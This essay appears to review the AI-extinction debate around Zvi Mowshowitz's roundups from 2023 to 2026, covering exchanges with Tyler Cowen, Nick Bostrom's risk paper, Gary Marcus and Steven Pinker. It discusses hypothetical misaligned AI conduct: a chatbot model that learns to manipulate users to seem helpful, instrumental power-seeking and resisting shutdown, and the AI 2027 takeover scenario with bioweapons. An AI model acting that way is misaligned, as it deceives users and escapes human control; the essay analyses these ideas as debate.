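The remaining kind is acceptance of humanity's replacement by AI. Hanson represented it in early summer 2023, but the five later instalments have no example. In mid-November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI wrote as if everyone agreed that AI should not transcend humanity. Mowshowitz had the chatbot Grok go through 240 of the replies, and reported that quite a lot of people openly wanted AI to do so. He called these people's moral confidence unjustified and bad for persuasion, but did not argue with them. He put the item in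 the section on worried people.

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, which draws partly on Mowshowitz's *Crux List*, has five groups, with nicknames ranging from "Fizzlers" to "Anthropociders". No group covers accusations about motives, because the taxonomy includes only positions that would defeat the case for worry if true, and AI could be just as dangerous even if every alarmist were greedy.

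### The exchange with Tyler Cowen

When an unworried person makes a longer argument, Mowshowitz often moves it out of the section. He devoted a whole post to Cowen, and in *AI #101* he gave separate sections to Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI who had offered six thoughts on safety, and to the economist Scott Sumner.

Cowen was already sceptical in a December 2022 talk, quoted in *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI [color him skeptical]* (2023). He described the fear as one of AI that "may pulp us into paperclips", and treated its connection with effective altruism as a question for historians and sociologists. He set out his case on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in late March 2023. He argued that people in rich countries have lived through an unusually calm period, in which technology did not overturn their way of life, and that AI will end it. Nobody can foresee the results,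 just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, so extinction is one remote possibility among many. "All the possibilities are distant, I cannot stress that enough," he wrote. Stagnation is also dangerous, he argued, and holding back might let China set the terms. He concluded that "we should take the plunge" and not get drawn into arguments about the details of AI.

Mowshowitz went through this passage by passage a day or so later in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*. He accepted Cowen's agnosticism about AI in the short term and about nearly every other technology, but not about AI above some level of intelligence, which he thought was fundamentally different. Cowen seemed to assume that doom requires a long chain of particular events, and Mowshowitz gave his usual reply that doom does not depend on any particular story.

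Others made the logical point more simply. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger, put the risk at 33 per cent in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, and noted that in most futures Cowen would therefore get to tease him for being silly. If there are a hundred possible futures, each with a 1 per cent chance, and people die out in 33 of them, then every one of those futures is "distant", yet the risk of extinction is 33 per cent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, objected to Cowen's remedy as well. He compared the debate to the choice in the pandemic between permanent lockdown and letting the virus spread unchecked, and proposed a crash programme on alignment, modelled on the American effort to speed up vaccines.

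The arithmetic shows that uncertainty does not make extinction unlikely, but it does not show how many of the hundred futures are fatal. Cowen was in effect counting past technologies, most of which people survived, while Mowshowitz was counting the possible ways a superintelligence might arrange the world, most of which have no people in them, so each man's count supported his own view. The answer depends on whether AI's goals will be anything like a random draw from all possible goals. A reader commenting under Mowshowitz's post addressed this, arguing that developers could build human preferences into a model from the start of its training. The reader said this would give the model a simple, short-sighted goal, close to what people intend, and no reason to deceive them.

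Cowen's later responses mostly asked for a different sort of argument, a formal model, and in November 2023 he said that somebody had finally produced one for some of the risks. In that model, machines make both consumer goods and copies of themselves, and people can see only roughly whether the mix is right. Machines that make too many copies gain market share until nobody produces any consumer goods, which only complete transparency about the machines prevents.

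Mowshowitz thought the model very narrow, but in *AI #37* he tried to extend it to chatbots. A chatbot divides a fixed number of words T between helpfulness H and manipulation M, so that T = H + M. Users cannot measure H directly, so they judge an answer by how helpful it seems, P(H, M), and use the chatbot more when P is high. If the chatbot is bad at manipulation, P is highest at M = 0 and people get an honest answer. Once it is good enough at manipulation, some answer with M above zero seems more helpful than the honest one. Training that rewards what users like will then lead to that answer, and so will competition between companies.

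He considered punishing machines that people catch cheating, and concluded that this works only while detection keeps up with the cheating. The weak point of his version is the assumption that manipulation would improve faster than people's ability to spot it, which the formula cannot show. He ended by saying he had no idea whether it helped.

Cowen and Mowshowitz were still arguing in late 2025. Cowen linked to Mowshowitz's commentary on Cowen's interview with Sam Altman, and Mowshowitz took up one point from Cowen's response, that Pablo Neruda's poetry is no good in translation. A week later Cowen suggested that calling AI a bubble could be a security blanket. Mowshowitz said he was usually reluctant to explain people's views by their motives, but that this was fair, and that Cowen should consider whether he was doing something similar himself.

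In December, in *AI #147*, Mowshowitz answered Cowen and another economist, Noah Smith, on the idea that a superintelligence might rewrite its goals so that it was always satisfied and had no need to take over the world's resources. The AI would have to judge this change by its current goals, and it would usually be a bad choice by that standard because nothing would then be working toward those goals. The exception is an AI whose original goal was a high score on its own measure of success. People would switch off an AI that had made itself blissful and useless, and keep adjusting the design until they had one that did something.

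The argument is a good one for an AI that steadily maximises a fixed function. People dispute how closely trained models resemble such an AI, and in the same passage Mowshowitz said that Gemini 3, Google's model at the time, might rewrite its goals in this way. He also told the two economists to "think for five minutes", which may discourage them from replying.

### The dial of progress

Mowshowitz had promised in June 2023 to explain why people he admired were making arguments he thought terrible, and his explanation was the "dial of progress". EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023), an August interview with the economist Russ Roberts, presents it as a theory of why debate about extinction is shallow. People assume that they must be either for technological progress or against it. On this account, someone like Cowen or Andreessen sees a society that has spent decades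 turning progress down, in housing, energy and medicine, and regards AI as the best chance to turn it up again. Such a person then sees any argument for caution about AI as another attempt to turn progress down, and pays little attention to its details.

The reaction to a small announcement in 2024 fits the theory well. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let an American government institute test their models before release, which placed no restrictions on anyone else. Mowshowitz quoted, in order, the top replies to Altman's post about it. Some said the government had crippled OpenAI, and others said OpenAI had captured the government and secured a monopoly. These claims can hardly both be true, but someone who had decided only that the announcement was anti-progress might write either one.

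Other people do not fit the theory. Reddy's argument depended on a view about consciousness and had little to do with a preference for technology. Mowshowitz himself is an exception, since he wants more houses and power plants but less advanced AI. In November 2025 he also sided with Andy Masley, an effective altruist who had been correcting exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use, and praised the author Karen Hao for correcting such an error in her book. Someone who simply wanted less technology would have left those claims alone. The theory is less useful for people with specific reasons, such as Cowen, than for people whose reasons are vague.

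### Whether Mowshowitz picks weak opponents

An obvious objection to the section is that anyone who collects posts from X can find a foolish version of any opinion. Mowshowitz chooses the posts, decides how long his answers are and has the last word. People who read the section every week may conclude that the other side has no better arguments.

The table partly supports this. Marcus and Hammond had written essays, but Marcus mostly agreed with Mowshowitz. Hammond asked how institutions would cope if AI worked like X-ray goggles, letting everyone see far more about each other. Mowshowitz praised the essay for pointing out that trade had not made China democratic. He also said that since people are still alive in Hammond's scenario, AI must have stalled soon after 2023. That inference assumes further progress would have killed everyone, which an unworried reader would dispute. None of the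 nine people in the table makes a full technical case that advanced AI is unlikely to kill everyone.

Better opponents appear in other parts of the roundups. In August 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that good AI can defend against bad AI, for example by designing vaccines that spread from person to person before anyone attacks. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #27* that vaccinating everyone in advance costs vastly more than the cheapest attack that would still work, and that the defending AI would need more and more control to keep up. That exchange, which deals with a real disagreement, has its own section.

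The section left out superforecasters in 2023 and still did in December 2025, when they were accused of listing a few ways AI might kill people, finding each one implausible, and stopping there. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the forecasting tournament, said that most of them had not even done that, because they could not see how AI would become different enough from ordinary technology. Mowshowitz called this the same error. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked what a person should conclude when an honest search finds nothing, and Mowshowitz conceded that it is some evidence of safety. If a search would miss a real danger half the time and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing should cut an estimate of 10 per cent to about 5. The forecasters may have searched badly, but ridiculing them does not show how badly.

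Mowshowitz never fully answers some of his strong opponents. In November 2025 he gave a section to John Pressman's essay on the varieties of doom, and said that much of it was interesting, much of it right and much of it wrong. His one specific criticism was that Pressman had multiplied seven small probabilities to get about 4 in 10 million, although the seven were closely related. Seven independent chances of about 12 per cent each multiply to that figure, but if the seven events always occur together, the answer is 12 per cent. Mowshowitz wrote that he did not have time to say more. In the same month he did reply to a critic who had called Anthropic deluded, and to several people who were merely rude.

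The most detailed optimistic case in any of these roundups is in the comments. After Mowshowitz wrote in September 2024 that he could not see how anyone could expect smarter machines and feel no concern, a reader argued that developers can write artificial training data that teaches a model good values before it is able to deceive anyone. The reader added that human values may be easier to learn than the skills needed to take over the world, because people have written so much about their values. Other readers objected that understanding what people value is different from wanting it, and that a model trained on human writing may pick up human vices too.

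## The section in 2026: Jensen Huang, laboratory employees and new sceptical essays

One instalment in February 2026, in *AI #156 Part 2*, consisted only of an angry quotation from Jensen Huang and a sentence of dismay from Mowshowitz, whose comment in the contents list was "Alas, Jensen Huang." Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use to train their models. His biographer, Stephen Witt, had asked him whether humanity was prepared for the risks AI might bring. Huang answered that "this cannot be a ridiculous sci-fi story", that he had not read Arthur C. Clarke's books and did not care about them, and that Nvidia's staff were "serious people doing serious work". Mowshowitz wrote that he had known Huang was "terrible on AI existential risk", but that this would be extraordinary ranting even from someone who thought the microphone was off.

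Mowshowitz took the quotation from a post by Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, so its wording is only as reliable as Todd's copy. Witt's book, *The Thinking Machine*, came out in spring 2025, so the outburst was not a response to anything that happened that winter.

Huang gave Mowshowitz little to answer, but Mowshowitz could have argued against him in a few lines. Jules Verne wrote about flying to the moon a century before anyone did it, so a danger that appears in science fiction can still be real. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who are serious people by Huang's standard, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A fuller reply would also have to address a better defence than Huang's, that a chip maker does not decide how its customers train their models. The entry is useful as news about a very powerful man's attitude, but it gives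 readers who share his impatience no reason to reconsider.

In the neighbouring section on worried people, Mowshowitz quoted the podcaster Jason Calacanis as saying he had never seen so many technologists so concerned about a technology. Mowshowitz wrote that Calacanis, judging by his other public statements, was not worried himself. This time Mowshowitz did not claim to know the motive: "I presume the usual reasons, but I'm not in the man's head."

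The post's best evidence for calm was in a different section again. A group called Active Site had given 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, three of them central to constructing a virus. Some could use language models and the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the people with models completed all three central tasks, against about 7 per cent of the others, although experts had predicted a large advantage for the models. Mowshowitz was suspicious and said, correctly, that the study was too small. With about 77 people in each group, roughly four succeeded with models and five without, and a trial of that size would more often than not miss even a doubling of the success rate. He put more weight on the researchers' estimate that models gave a boost of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. He also pointed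 out that the models were well behind the best available and that many participants used them badly. The experts' forecast had still failed, and he did not ask what that implied for similar forecasts.

### Nick Bostrom's paper on accepting the risk

Mowshowitz devoted a separate section of the same post, "A Very Bad Paper", to a new paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had done much to start the debate about extinction. Bostrom asked how much risk of extinction people should accept if superintelligence could also save those now alive from dying of old age. He counted only how long existing people could expect to live.

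The argument compares two assumed life expectancies, 56 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if it does not kill everyone. The second figure is the average lifespan of people who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it gives an expected (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 56 as long as *p* is below 96 per cent. Critics focused on that percentage.

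Mowshowitz called the 1,400-year assumption a serious error because it makes no sense in a world transformed by superintelligence. The number matters less than he suggested. If success gave people only 200 years, the break-even risk would still be 72 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on the decision to count only the lifespans of people now alive, and he objected to that too. He wrote that the paper put no value on future people, and he passed on a critic's point that, by its reasoning, one extra second of life for each living person would justify making everyone infertile.

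He also appealed to what people want, citing a poll in which a majority put the acceptable risk below 1 per cent. He doubted that they would insist on so strict a limit if they really faced the choice, but expected their limit to stay low. He also noted that almost nobody spends much on research against ageing, which suggests that people value long life less than the paper assumes. This second point is weak, because he also thinks society should spend at least several orders of magnitude more on such research. If people are wrong to spend so little, their spending is poor evidence of how much risk they should accept.

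Mowshowitz quoted a better objection from the researcher Jan Kulveit. Living people want things besides longer lives, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end, so someone can care only about people who already exist and still reject the calculation. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, observed that by the calculation's reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

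The 96 per cent figure also applies to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, and does not cover building it later. About 60 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, so about 7 per cent of those now alive would die during a ten-year delay. If building at once carried a 20 per cent risk of extinction, the average living person would do better to wait if the delay brought the risk below about 14 per cent. So even someone who considers only their own survival, and would accept a very high risk rather than never build superintelligence, could prefer to go slowly.

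Bostrom replied to his critics that he had deliberately considered only this narrow view, and that "I would not argue that this is the correct stance". Mowshowitz reported the reply but argued that Bostrom must have known readers would reduce the paper to "Bostrom wants to accelerate". Philosophers often work out what follows from a view they do not hold, and a misreading on social media does not make the reasoning wrong. The complaint about presentation is fairer, because framing a decision about everybody's survival around one moral view lends that view some authority. Mowshowitz's treatment of the paper includes quotations, objections and a reply from the person criticised, which the Huang entry lacks.

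### A reader's complaint about tone

A commenter on the post found it "so, so weird" that Mowshowitz is diplomatic toward people he believes have chosen to kill everyone, yet abuses anti-AI populists for reasoning badly. The commenter thought Mowshowitz and the populists had similar concerns, because they fear the loss of jobs and he fears the loss of every job. The commenter suspected he held a grudge.

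Parts of the post support this. Mowshowitz discussed a report by the writer Jasmine Sun on the varied people in Washington who hate AI. He called many of their concerns "phantoms" and said that their coalition left out those worried about extinction "because those are the people with epistemics and principles". He also quoted several OpenAI employees and discussed alignment with them almost as colleagues.

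He was also harsh about the companies. Sun had heard from friends at the laboratories that they had no time for policy, and Mowshowitz answered that they should make some, because "they're about to get us all killed". The "ruthless liars" he attacked were people who had convinced lawmakers that fear of extinction is a marketing stunt, a description that fits the industry's allies better than its populist enemies. He wondered how long safety advocates should keep correcting false claims about data centres for the benefit of an industry that attacks them, though he was not yet ready to stop ("very much not there"). He called an AI policy platform from the New York politician Alex Bores mostly solid, though it included retraining for workers and a tax on large companies to fund an "AI dividend".

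So his politeness seems to depend more on how well he thinks a person reasons than on how much harm he expects from that person's work. This explains the pattern without assuming he holds a grudge, but the reader could still object that building a dangerous machine is worse than exaggerating how much water it uses.

By November, Mowshowitz was blunter about people who build AI. Scott Alexander had criticised SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), a strategy in which people at AI companies stop work and tell others why. Alexander supported a global pause but thought too many people were demanding individual action too loudly. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason". In a heading, he called such work "Deontologically Evil", meaning wrong regardless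 of its results. He still thought that he and Alexander differed less in practice than it appeared.

### "Some lab employees"

The section remained irregular in the autumn. *AI #194* (2026), on 12 November, had neither the section nor its worried counterpart. A week later, *AI #195* (2026) had only the worried section, which included Elon Musk. Both sections returned on 26 November in *AI #196* (2026). In the worried section Mowshowitz wrote "Mustafa Suleyman", the name of the head of Microsoft AI, and in the other he wrote "Some lab employees."

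The people in both sections that week therefore came from the industry, and employees of the same companies disagreed in public. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

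### Gary Marcus on the missing route to extinction

Coxon's warnings led to one of the year's more substantial sceptical essays, Marcus's (2026) *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Coxon had told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years, and Marcus told readers that neither they nor Cooper needed to worry about that. Marcus nevertheless found Coxon's account of what the companies' staff believed credible and valuable, and defended him against false stories about his career. He also found it terrifying that people would go on building a technology they considered so dangerous.

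Marcus's main objection is that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not simply be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being. He does not believe that machines are superintelligent or want to take over now, though he presumes that superintelligence will come eventually. He says he has never seen the worried side explain the extinction with any sophistication, and that its members underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. He praises it as a call to take AI risk seriously, but finds its account of the extinction weak and unconvincing.

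Marcus is right that killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. Humans live on every continent and can survive in small groups, and no war or plague in recorded history has come close to killing them all. Showing that AI would cause a catastrophe is therefore not enough to show that it would cause extinction. But his demand assumes a war against an enemy that sets out to destroy people. Humans have wiped out many species without fighting them, by taking over the land they lived on, and an AI economy that kept expanding could do the same to humans. Mowshowitz has relied on this kind of argument since 2023. Marcus could reply that this would happen slowly enough for people to notice and resist, and the dispute would then be about whether they would still be able to resist.

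Marcus also argues that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time someone warns that AI will kill us all. He adds that the safety research worried people funded hasn't produced a working solution to the core problem. Neither charge, if true, would show that the danger isn't real. The second is close to what Hubinger concedes. The first is harder to assess, since investors could also see fast-growing revenue and better models, and Marcus gives no way to separate these causes.

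It is unclear whether Mowshowitz answered this essay in September. In his November reply to Alexander, he took the opposite view to the essay's on people like Coxon, under the heading "People Quitting Major Labs While Raising Alarms Obviously Works". Marcus also fits an observation by the journalist Matthew Yglesias, which Mowshowitz endorsed in February, that many people are optimistic about the results of AI because they are pessimistic about its abilities. Marcus's confidence about 2030 depends partly on superintelligence not arriving soon, an assumption that became harder to rely on within weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193* that Anthropic had warned investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI.

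### Steven Pinker and the date of doomsday

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had been sceptical of AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he argued that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with the desire for power. In autumn 2026, some of his social media posts provoked Alexander into challenging him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. He accepted that AI has real dangers, but thought that doomerism might make things worse.

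Alexander agreed about debates. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), he wrote that he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI "has been dishonorable" and California law forbids duels.

In late November, Pinker published a longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It begins with the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others had published in April 2025. In that ending, a superintelligent AI spends months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. When humans get in the way, it infects almost everyone with biological weapons that spread quietly, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines. Pinker heads this part "Really? Really?" He adds that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, higher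 than the chance of Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

Marcus and Pinker together put worried people in an awkward position. Marcus complains that they never explain how AI would kill the last survivors. *AI 2027* does explain it, including for those in submarines, and Pinker cites the explanation as a reason for disbelief. Readers can reasonably doubt the chemical spray and the drones and still think extinction is likely enough to worry about, since the case for worry never depended on one story. But they are also entitled to ask for at least one believable route to extinction, and a scenario that most people find absurd does not provide one.

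The comparison with Rubio is less damaging than it sounds, because bettors can make money by correcting a bad price on a nomination, but nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. Alexander's figures are therefore personal judgements, as Pinker implies, but so is any much lower figure that Pinker might prefer. A few days later, Shermer (2026) interviewed him in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*. The interview was to cover where the figures come from, what "superintelligence" means and whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

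That last question is the important one. The usual answer to Pinker, known as instrumental convergence, is that gaining power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motive does not refute this, because a chess program takes control of the board without any love of territory. How far the idea applies to real systems depends on how single-mindedly they pursue goals. In February Mowshowitz had quoted Yudkowsky's complaint that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects an AI that is not "monomaniacal" to escape the problem. Someone who shares Amodei's expectation could accept the general argument and be far less worried than Yudkowsky.

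Pinker also notes that 2027 was about six weeks away and that the scenario's forecasters had called it the most likely single year, though he acknowledges that their median forecasts were somewhat later. The most likely year can come well before the median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely year but will still probably pass without disaster.

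Mowshowitz seems not to have answered Pinker's essay by early December. He did not mention it in the introduction to *AI #196*, three days after it appeared, or in the introduction to *AI #197* (2026), where he focused more on whether people would hand power to an aligned superintelligence. He had already addressed the question of dates in *AI #194*, eleven days before Pinker published. He warned that if nothing drastic happened in 2027, some people would call everyone who had thought it possible "discredited", and he told readers not to fall for this. He wrote that worried forecasters should lose some credibility in that case, but only about as much as the forecaster Nate Silver would have lost in 2016 if Hillary Clinton had won after he gave Donald Trump a real chance.

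The arithmetic supports him for a single year. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of upheaval in 2027, another gives 1 per cent, and a reader trusts them equally. If the year passes quietly, the reader's confidence in the first should fall from 50 to about 41 per cent. After five quiet years with the same forecasts each year, it should fall to about 15 per cent, so worried people cannot use the excuse indefinitely. Mowshowitz accepted that they should lose some credibility, and told readers to be ready for life to look mostly normal in 2029. He also wrote that people who make the "discredited" argument are "usually in deeply bad faith", without naming any of them.
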